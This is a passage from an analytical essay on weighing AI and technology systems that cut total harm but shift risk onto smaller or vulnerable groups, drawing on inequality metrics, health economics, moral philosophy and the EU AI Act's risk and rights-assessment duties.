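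Virginia also shows that looking at only one kind of disadvantage can miss vulnerable people. The most exposed tenth of white residents faced considerably more pollution than the most exposed tenth of minority residents, and the median exposure of poor people was more than three times that of others. Boyce and colleagues infer that poor white people bore a disproportionate share of the pollution, which an analyst who ranked people only by race would have missed.

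*Alignment of Air Pollution Exposure Inequality Metrics with Environmental Justice and Equity* (Chambliss, La Frinere-Sandoval and colleagues, 2024) recommends using two kinds of measure together. The first identifies who the most exposed people are, and the second measures the exposure of people whom social disadvantage makes more vulnerable. Using both seems sensible for AI systems too, since the first can identify a group that nobody thought to check.

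### Weighting the benefits of an indoor air rule

Sheriff and Maguire, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), tried their formulas on a 2010 law that limits formaldehyde from pressed wood. The gas irritates the eyes and can cause cancer. High formaldehyde levels in trailers that housed people after Hurricane Katrina partly motivated the law. But levels are usually highest in new or newly renovated homes, so it wasn't obvious that poorer people would benefit most.

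They used the EPA's models to compare no law, the law's standards, and a stricter ban on resins with added formaldehyde. The table shows cases of eye irritation per 1,000 people, with the Kolm-Pollak EDE in brackets. They derived *k* from an α of 0.25.

| Group | No law | Law's standards | No added formaldehyde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.42 (6.50) | 4.78 (5.58) | 3.26 (3.65) |
| Black | 5.59 (6.55) | 4.85 (5.49) | 3.16 (3.40) |
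| Hispanic | 5.96 (7.36) | 5.21 (6.23) | 3.42 (3.92) |
| White | 5.25 (6.30) | 4.66 (5.45) | 3.26 (3.67) |
| Below the poverty line | 5.65 (6.77) | 4.87 (5.58) | 3.15 (3.43) |

Without the law, the average risk is 5.42, but inequality makes the situation as bad as if everyone had a risk of 6.50. Nearly all of this inequality is between people in the same racial or income group, probably because their homes differ, so comparing group averages would miss most of it.

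Both options reduce the average and the EDE for every group, so weighting doesn't change which is best for health, but it does change how much each is worth. The law's health benefits are worth 5 cents per person without weighting and 7 cents with it. The stricter ban adds another 15 cents without weighting and 20 cents with it. If the law had cost 6 cents per person, it would have failed an ordinary cost-benefit test but passed a weighted one.

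Converting harms into money also reversed one of the results. People below the poverty line had higher risks of both eye irritation and cancer than people above it, but their losses were valued at less, $1.36 per person compared with $1.50. Sheriff and Maguire explain that the two groups differ in age and that the EPA's method discounts cancers expected further in the future. An analyst who weighted only the money figures would have concluded that poorer people were better off.

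Because every group gained, this case shows that the calculation is practical but doesn't test it on a harm shift.

### Do inequality measures belong in risk analysis?

Cox (2012), in *Air Pollution and Health Risk Inequality*, questions a proposal to use the Atkinson index to choose air pollution policies. He contrasts relatively uncontroversial jobs for the state, such as keeping food safe and controlling pollution, with the more controversial job of making outcomes fairer. He also points out that the index, which the proposal applies to risk, was designed for incomes and measures one variable at a time.

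Looking at one risk at a time can mislead. Suppose air pollution kills 2 people per 10,000 each year in one town and 1 in another, while other causes kill 60 in the first town and 90 in the second. Halving pollution deaths in the first town makes the two towns equal on pollution but widens the gap in total deaths from 29 to 30.

Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, accept some criticisms of existing studies but argue for adjusting the formulas rather than abandoning them. They now recommend EDEs over inequality indexes because an EDE accounts for both the amount of harm and how unequally it is distributed. This addresses the problem with the income formula but not the case of the two towns, where an analyst would have to measure total risk or lifetime health instead of one hazard.

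Others have objected that the approach relies on the idea of moving risk from one person to another, and that such transfers make sense for money but not for health. Levy and colleagues answer that decisions about pollution control already transfer risk, because they determine who is exposed. Software that reorders a queue of scans also transfers risk.

Cox's doubt about the role of the state is harder to settle with better formulas. But leaving out weights doesn't make an analysis neutral, because a plain total gives everyone a weight of 1.

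### Weights in government appraisal

Circular A-4 guides US federal agencies in weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version asks them to describe separately how the effects fall on different groups. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023 with a version that also let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the new version applied to proposed rules starting in March 2024.

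In January 2025, the White House executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* required the budget office to revoke the newer version. The office did so in February, and the 2003 version is in force again.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guidance, replaced all earlier editions in February. It tells officials to consider who receives the benefits of a proposal and who bears the costs, and to show which groups end up better or worse off when money moves between them. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes its stronger encouragement to use weighting where relevant. But London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* says the new edition repeats the importance of distributional analysis without adding major new guidance.

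Income weights are based on the idea that an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The elasticity of marginal utility, *η*, measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. A pound is worth (average income ÷ the person's income)^*η* times as much to that person as to someone on an average income. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an elasticity of 1.0 when comparing present and future benefits, and cites published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. For someone with half the average income, these figures would give weights of 2.0, 2.5 and 2.8.

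The smaller group's weight would reach the break-even value of 3.6 if its income were about 28% to 43% of the larger group's, depending on the elasticity. This calculation makes sense for losses of money, such as a wrongly stopped benefit payment, but not for injuries or deaths, because a year of life isn't worth more to someone merely because they are poor. The Green Book's discount rates reflect this. The rate for health benefits is 1.5% instead of the standard 3.5%, because the value of an extra year of life doesn't fall as people get richer.

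Giving more weight to a poor person's injury therefore needs a different justification, such as the view that people with worse lives have a stronger claim to help.

### Weights in health economics

Health economists have gone furthest in putting such weights into practice, with distributional cost-effectiveness analysis. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, divide the method into two stages. The analyst first estimates how each option would change the distribution of health between social groups, then judges the resulting distributions on both total health and unfair inequality. The second stage typically uses an EDE, calculated here for health, so a higher value is better.

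England's bowel cancer screening programme is an example. With a fixed budget, the health service could send an extra reminder to everyone or a more intensive one to people in the poorest areas. The universal reminder produces more health in total, while the targeted one reduces inequality. The targeted reminder becomes the better choice when aversion to inequality is above 8 on Atkinson's scale or 0.12 on Kolm's. The English survey's values of 10.95 and 0.15 are above these thresholds, so the public's stated preferences favour targeting. Neither margin is large, and a different survey could reverse the result.

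Other researchers have since used the survey's values as a standard. For example, *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* uses both values to compare ways of preventing falls.

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis has rarely been applied to harm shifts. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age* (Cookson, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 54 studies, of which 78% found that the programme improved equity and only 6% found that it worsened equity. Cookson and colleagues suspect publication bias, because analysts may be more likely to study equity, or to publish the results, when they expect good news.

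### Weights inside AI systems

Developers can also train a model to minimise a weighted measure. One method, tilted empirical risk minimisation, uses the Kolm-Pollak formula with prediction error in place of harm. When *k* is close to zero, this is ordinary training for the lowest average error. When *k* is very large, training concentrates on the worst errors, and when applied to group error rates, it becomes the worst-group training described earlier.

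In the screening example, with errors measured in percentage points, training would choose the middle cutoff (errors of 6% and 20%) when *k* is below about 0.17 and the low cutoff (10% in both groups) when *k* is above that. A developer could therefore pick a point between the two extremes, but would have to defend the choice of *k*.

The same formula can help judge a finished system. In the radiology queue example, triage software cuts the wait from 40 minutes to 9.5 for nine in ten patients with the urgent condition, and raises it to 47.6 for the one in ten whom the software misses. The EDE of these patients' waits falls unless *k* is above about 0.3 per minute. At that level, an extra minute counts ten times as much for someone who has waited 47.6 minutes as for someone who has waited 40. That weighting might be reasonable if a treatment stopped working at around 45 minutes, but otherwise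 it is hard to defend.

Some systems already weight risks in ways their designers may not have chosen deliberately. The collective planner in Tolksdorf and colleagues' driving simulations gives the automated car's own risk as much weight as the average risk to everyone else. The car's risk therefore counts the same as another road user's when only one is nearby, but four times as much as each road user's when there are four. As a result, a pedestrian gets less weight on a busy street than on a quiet one, even though the risk to that pedestrian may be no smaller.

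## Deciding when a lower total justifies a shifted harm

Weights are useful only to someone who accepts that a large enough gain for one group can make up for a loss to another, and some moral rules don't allow this. In the two-group example, a regulator can release the system, resulting in 840 harms a year (540 in the larger group and 300 in the smaller), or refuse it, leaving the total at 1,100 (900 and 200). Five well-known rules lead to different choices.

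### Minimising total harm

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the least harm. The argument for it is short:

1. A harm of a given severity is equally bad whoever suffers it.
2. So 840 such harms are less bad than 1,100.
3. A regulator should choose the least bad option available.

The regulator should therefore release the system. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* adds two practical reasons for driverless cars to minimise expected harm. A car that does so always has an action to take, whereas one that follows fixed rules can be left without one when its rules conflict. Investigators can also trace the harm-minimising car's calculations after a crash. But the article also describes a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises harm will always hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to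 survive, and many people would find that unfair.

John Rawls objected that adding up everyone's gains and losses treats society as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation now to be healthier later, because the same person gets both the pain and the benefit. But when harm shifts onto a smaller group, its members get nothing from the larger group's lower risk.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the people the system would protect are separate individuals too. Rejecting the system leaves at least 360 people a year in the larger group suffering harm it would have prevented. These people are easy to overlook because nobody can name them and nobody sues over an unreleased product. Defenders sometimes add that if regulators always minimised total harm, nearly everyone would be safer in the long run. That is plausible only if the losses fall on different people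 each time, but they often fall on the same people repeatedly.

### Possible and actual compensation

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed approving a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. They reasoned from a premise few people dispute, that a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. If the winners gain enough to repay the losers in full, the change and the repayment together would be such an improvement. They treated whether to make the repayment as a separate question, which governments can settle through taxes and benefits. On this reasoning, a regulator can approve the change because repayment is possible, even if nobody makes it.

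Suppose everyone values avoiding a 1-in-1,000 chance of the harm at $10. Releasing the system is then worth $4 a year to each member of the larger group, or $3.6 million in all. It costs each member of the smaller group $10, or $1 million in all. The larger group could pay the smaller group $1 million and keep $2.6 million, so the system passes.

The obvious objection to this test is that people who are harmed gain nothing from compensation that is never paid. The test also gives less protection to people with less money. If members of the smaller group were poor and could afford only $5 to avoid the same risk, their loss would count as $500,000, although just as many of them would be harmed. Adler makes a similar complaint about US regulation in *Risk Equity*. A presidential order requires agencies to maximise net benefits and lists "equity" among the benefits, but it doesn't define equity,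 and the usual test of net benefits doesn't account for who receives them.

Economists often reply that taxes can redistribute money more efficiently than safety rules can. This is a reasonable answer for lost income but a much weaker one for injuries. A tax office also has no way of knowing who the system made worse off.

Adler describes a stricter proposal by the economist Scott Farrow that requires a policy to pass the Kaldor-Hicks test and also actually compensate a "sensitive group", such as people on low incomes. In the example, the compensation would cost each member of the larger group about $1.11 a year. Adler objects that the proposal ignores inequalities among people outside the listed groups. For example, weaker limits on air pollution could kill people with lung disease who are neither poor nor from a minority. A regulator could meet part of this objection by requiring compensation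 for any group whose risk rises.

The operator would also have to decide whether to pay before or after harm occurs. Paying everyone in the smaller group $10 in advance is simple, but $10 does little for those who are later injured. If the operator pays only people who are harmed, it can't tell which of the 300 would have been harmed anyway. It could pay all 300 $10,000 each, or $3 million in total, which is still less than the larger group's gain. Neither method can compensate someone who has died.

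### Leaving no group worse off

A stricter regulator could refuse any system that raises a group's risk above its baseline. This rule assumes that people have a claim not to be made less safe for others' benefit, however large that benefit, unless they agree or receive adequate compensation. Under this rule, the regulator should refuse the system because it raises the smaller group's risk from 2.0 to 3.0 per 1,000. Koopman's demand that robotaxis match a careful driver in every specific situation, including around stopped school buses, has a similar structure.

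A rule against making any group worse off gives every group a veto. If a system prevented all 900 harms in the larger group but added one a year in the smaller group, the regulator would still have to refuse it. The rule also protects the existing distribution of risk, even when it is unfair. If ambulances have always reached a wealthy district first, software that sent them to the most urgent cases would make that district worse off, so the rule would forbid it.

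Supporters can answer by treating the rule as a strong presumption. They could apply it to groups chosen in advance, allow a small margin as in a non-inferiority test, and make exceptions for consent, compensation or an unfair baseline. Developers would then mainly have to look for a better design before asking anyone to accept a loss. Someone would still have to set the margin and decide which baselines are unfair, so the hard choice seems to remain, but the burden of proof would fall on the people who want to release the system.

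### Giving priority to the worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Benefits to better-off people still count, so a large enough gain for them can outweigh a loss to someone worse off. A regulator who accepts this view should give extra weight to harms that fall on the worse off, then add up all the harms. If the smaller group is worse off, the regulator should release the system when the weight on that group's harms is below the break-even value of 3.6 and refuse it when the weight is higher.

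Critics object that this rule settles nothing until someone picks a weight, and that people can pick whichever weight gives the answer they want. But the other rules imply weights too. Minimising total harm weights all harm equally, and always protecting the worst-off group gives that group's harm unlimited weight. A regulator can limit the temptation to cheat by publishing the weight before seeing the results.

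It is also unclear who counts as worse off, since a group at higher risk of one harm may be better off in other ways. Adler would therefore look at whole lives. The analyst would first predict how each option changes everyone's chances of different lifetime histories of income, health and lifespan. The analyst would then convert each history into a measure of well-being and combine these measures in a way that is sensitive to inequality.

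Adler admits that the data needed to put health and income on one scale don't yet exist, and proposes surveys to collect them. One stopgap Adler suggests is to use lifetime income alone. That would be a poor choice for most of the systems discussed here, because it would miss any injury that didn't affect earnings.

### Protecting the worst-off group first

This rule comes from Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls thought that people choosing principles for their society from behind the veil would make the worst position as good as possible if they had no idea of the odds and that position might be intolerable. In the example, the worst-off group's risk is 2.0 per 1,000 if the regulator refuses the system and 3.0 if the regulator releases it, so under this rule the regulator should refuse.

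The economist John Harsanyi started from nearly the same thought experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that someone who could turn out to be anyone should assume an equal chance of being each person. In the example, that person would face a risk of 1.10 per 1,000 without the system and 0.84 with it, and so would choose to release the system. Harsanyi's version fits the example better, because the chance of being in the smaller group is known to be one in ten.

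Giving the worst-off group absolute priority leads to the same extreme result as the veto, where one added harm outweighs 900 prevented. Rawls's defenders reply that he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not individual products. That is a fair reading, but it means his argument supports using the rule here only indirectly. The case for the rule is strongest when the harm would ruin someone's life and everyone else would gain little.

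### Equality and levelling down

None of these five rules treats equality as valuable in itself. Anyone who does must answer the levelling-down objection. Suppose a change raised the larger group's risk from 1.0 to 2.0 per 1,000 and left the smaller group's at 2.0. The groups would face equal risk, but 900 more people a year would be harmed and nobody would be safer. If equality is good in itself, this change makes things better in one respect, which many people find absurd.

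Some egalitarians, including the philosopher Larry Temkin, accept that conclusion but reply that a change can be better in one respect and still terrible overall. People who give priority to the worse off don't need this reply, because they care about how badly off people are, not about the gap between them.

Refusing the unequal-gain system described at the start because it widened the gap would be levelling down, since both groups would be worse off, with 252 more harms a year in the larger group and 8 more in the smaller. The levelling-down objection doesn't apply to refusing a system that shifts harm, because that refusal spares the smaller group 100 harms a year. An argument against that refusal has to rest on the harm to people the system would have protected.

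### Imposing a risk and failing to remove one

Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If they are right, the 100 harms that the system adds should count for more than 100 of the harms it prevents.

The trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway tram, suggests that it also matters how someone causes a harm. As *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* recounts, many people think a bystander may divert the tram from five people onto one, but may not push a man in front of it to save the five, even though each choice kills one person and saves five. A common explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means to stop the tram, whereas diverting the tram harms the one person as a side effect.

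Most harm shifts look more like diverting the tram. When triage software moves a patient with a blood clot up the queue, the patients behind wait longer, but the hospital isn't using them to help anyone, since the patient with the clot would be seen just as quickly if the others had never come in. That makes the delay easier to justify, though it may still be worse than failing to help.

There is a good argument against relying on this distinction in hospitals. A hospital that reads scans in order of arrival has chosen that order, and its choice delays people with urgent conditions. It owes a duty of care to every patient in the queue, so it can't easily dismiss one delay as something it merely failed to prevent. The distinction matters more when a company endangers people who previously had nothing to do with it, such as pedestrians on a street where it starts operating driverless cars.

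### Judging risks beforehand or harms afterwards

Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), hold that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether a principle could reasonably be rejected, they compare individuals' complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. They disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the risk a person faced beforehand or the harm that person eventually suffered.

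Before release, each member of the smaller group can complain that releasing the system raises their yearly risk of harm by 1.0 in 1,000. Each member of the larger group can complain that refusing it denies them a 0.4-in-1,000 reduction in that risk. The smaller group's complaint is stronger, so the regulator should refuse.

Whichever choice the regulator makes, some people will later be harmed because of it. If the harms are equally severe, a person harmed because of the release has no stronger complaint than a person harmed because of a refusal. Scanlon allows the number of people harmed to break such ties, and refusing leaves more people harmed, so the regulator should release the system.

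Judging beforehand also makes the answer depend on what people know. If nobody could tell who belonged to which group, each person's risk would appear to fall from 1.10 to 0.84 per 1,000, and nobody would have a complaint. Breaking the results down by group gives the smaller group a complaint without changing what happens to anyone. A company could therefore avoid complaints by not collecting the data. The natural fix is to judge risk by the information the company could reasonably have obtained.

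Judging afterwards has a different problem. It could rule out ordinary activities that benefit everyone. Suppose a vaccine prevents a moderately serious disease but kills one child in a million. Every parent might reasonably accept that risk. Yet if millions of children get the vaccine, some will almost certainly die, and they will have a stronger complaint than any child who merely catches the disease. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging beforehand partly for this reason. His critics reply that if a policy is almost certain to kill someone, not knowing who it will be shouldn't make the death easier to justify.

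*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* proposes a middle position, in which the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. To support this, it notes that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $9.4 million for preventing one expected death when it compared safety improvements. That doesn't allow anyone to pay $9.4 million to kill a person, and most people don't use such a figure when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners.

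In the two-group example, the distribution of the 100 extra harms would then matter. If they are spread evenly over 100,000 people, each person faces an additional risk of 1 in 1,000. If they all fall on 200 people whom the operator could have identified in advance, perhaps because they have failing kidneys, each of those people faces an additional risk of 1 in 2. The group's average risk is the same in both cases, but the second is much harder to defend.

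### Who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, recommends identifying who is exposed, who benefits and who decides in any decision about risk. He then asks how these roles overlap, for example whether the exposed people share in the benefit, whether they had the relevant information and a say in the decision, and whether the decision-maker profits from their exposure.

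The table applies this to one case from the hospital evidence and two hypothetical ones:

| Case | Who bears the added risk | Who benefits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage software for scans | Patients whose urgent condition it misses | Patients whose urgent condition it flags | The hospital |
| Driverless cars that endanger pedestrians | Pedestrians | Passengers and the company | The company and the licensing authority |
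| Chatbot update that gives vulnerable users worse advice | The most vulnerable users | Most other users and the company | The company |

The triage software is the easiest to justify. Patients don't know beforehand whether the software will flag or miss them, and those with the urgent condition wait much less on average, so most patients would have good reason to agree to it. A pedestrian who never rides in a driverless car has no similar reason to agree, and the company that makes the decision also profits from it.

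Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On this view, gains from one technology can offset losses from another. Suppose a second system cuts the smaller group's rate by 1.5 per 1,000 and raises the larger group's by 0.1. With both systems in use, the larger group's rate would be 0.7, down from 1.0 originally, and the smaller group's would be 1.5, down from 2.0. But the second system may never arrive, so a regulator who relies on this argument should check that the smaller group actually gains overall, as in cumulative impact screening.

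Consent can reduce the harm as well as make it easier to justify. If 60% of the smaller group opted out and returned to the baseline risk, the system would add 40 harms a year instead of 100, and the total would fall to 780. But consent is meaningful only if people know about the risk and have a reasonable alternative. Pedestrians can't opt out of meeting driverless cars, and someone with no doctor to call may have no alternative to a chatbot.

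The example also treats every harm as equally severe. If the larger group's harms were broken wrists and the smaller group's were deaths, releasing the system would prevent 360 broken wrists and cause 100 deaths. Hardly anyone would accept that, because a death is far more than 3.6 times as bad as a broken wrist. The case for refusal can also be stronger if the smaller group is already disadvantaged, as it is under New Jersey's law on polluting facilities.

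A mistake is easier to risk if the operator can reverse it. A benefits office can repay money it wrongly withheld, though it may not be able to undo an eviction that followed. Operators can also limit the damage by first releasing the system to a tenth of the population for six months, which would add about 5 harms in the smaller group instead of 50. But a pilot of that size would include only about 10,000 members of the group, too few to reliably detect the increase.

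### Comparing release and refusal with a redesign

A regulator seldom has to choose only between releasing a system and refusing it. The retuned version of the system, introduced earlier, is a third option:

| Option | Larger group, harms a year | Smaller group, harms a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Release | 540 | 300 | 840 |
| Retune, then release | 675 | 190 | 865 |

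The retuned version prevents 235 harms a year compared with refusal, which is 90% of the original system's net benefit, and both groups are safer than before. Choosing it over the original system results in 25 more harms a year in total, but 110 fewer in the smaller group.

This changes the recommendation under three of the five rules:

| Rule | Release or refuse | With the retuned version available |
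|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | Release | Release the original |
| Winners could compensate losers | Release | Release the original |
| No group worse off | Refuse | Release the retuned version |
| Priority to the worse off | Release if the weight is below 3.6 | Release the retuned version if the weight is above about 1.2 |
| Worst-off group first | Refuse | Release the retuned version |

Someone who gives the worse off even slightly more weight should therefore prefer the retuned version. If the operator can tell the groups apart, it would be better still to use the original system for the larger group and the retuned one for the smaller. The total would be 730, and all five rules would favour this arrangement. Splitting the versions is possible for a chatbot or a hospital phone line, but a driverless car can't use one version for its passengers and another for the pedestrians around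 it.

Redesigning a system takes time, during which people remain unprotected. Suppose the retuning takes six months. Releasing the original system in the meantime would prevent 180 harms in the larger group and add 50 in the smaller. Once the retuned version was in use, the smaller group would suffer 10 fewer harms a year than before either system, so it would take five years to make up for those 50, and the people who gained might not be the ones who lost. A regulator could reasonably allow a short interim release if the harms were minor and the developer had a firm deadline, because without a deadline a temporary harm shift can easily become permanent.

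European law compares alternatives in a similar way. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU measures must be suitable for a legitimate aim, necessary and balanced. A measure is unnecessary if a less restrictive one would be equally effective, and unbalanced if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. The paper applies these tests to the burden that safety evaluations place on AI developers, but a regulator could borrow them for harm shifts. The retuned version is slightly less effective than the original, so the necessity test wouldn't rule out the original. The regulator would have to decide whether preventing 25 more harms in total was worth adding 110 to the smaller group. Mougan and colleagues say such balancing ultimately requires a value judgement, informed by science.

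### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has two main provisions on harm to vulnerable groups from "high-risk" AI systems. Article 9 covers the companies that supply these systems, and Article 27 covers some of the organisations that use them.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires suppliers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Suppliers must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

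Article 9 doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk or explain how to weigh one group's loss against another's gain. Suppliers must test against metrics and probability thresholds that they define themselves in advance. In the two-group example, a supplier could consider the smaller group, record that its risk would rise by half, and still judge the result acceptable. The article also doesn't establish whether the duty to reduce risks through design favours the retuned version, which lowers one group's risk by raising the other's compared with the original.

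*Article 27* requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must list the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to each, and what they will do if those harms occur, then send the results to the authority that supervises the market. This would reveal many harm shifts, but the article doesn't require a comparison with a baseline or set a level of harm at which an organisation must stop.

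Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026:

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

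Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company could keep selling an older system that shifts harm without having to meet Article 9.

The two articles also leave out much of the AI discussed here. Software that prioritises scans normally counts as a medical device, so Article 9 will cover it but Article 27 usually won't. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle laws, and a general-purpose chatbot is usually outside both articles unless its supplier intends it for a high-risk use.

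The 2026 regulation makes harm shifts easier to detect. It lets suppliers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must meet strict conditions, including deleting the data afterwards. This could help with the missing group records that made the child protection results so uncertain, although the new permission for organisations that only use a system doesn't require them to look for bias.

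In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the Article 27 assessment. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and organisations will have to use the final version, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. *Proposing PaFRIA* points out that the Act's introductory text suggests involving the people affected. Doing so would give them some part in the decision, which is one of the things Hansson asks about.

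*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a separate method for EU-funded researchers that goes further in limiting trade-offs. The note expressly isn't official EU guidance. As Rijo (2026) describes the method in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. An improvement in health therefore can't hide a serious threat to privacy. But in the two-group example both groups face the same kind of harm, so researchers would also have to avoid averaging across people.

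*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities can require closer scrutiny before a public body uses a system. On that reading, a country could require its hospitals and benefits offices to show either that no vulnerable group would be worse off or that no practical redesign would avoid the loss. It would have less freedom to add to Article 9, because suppliers' duties are meant to be the same throughout the EU.
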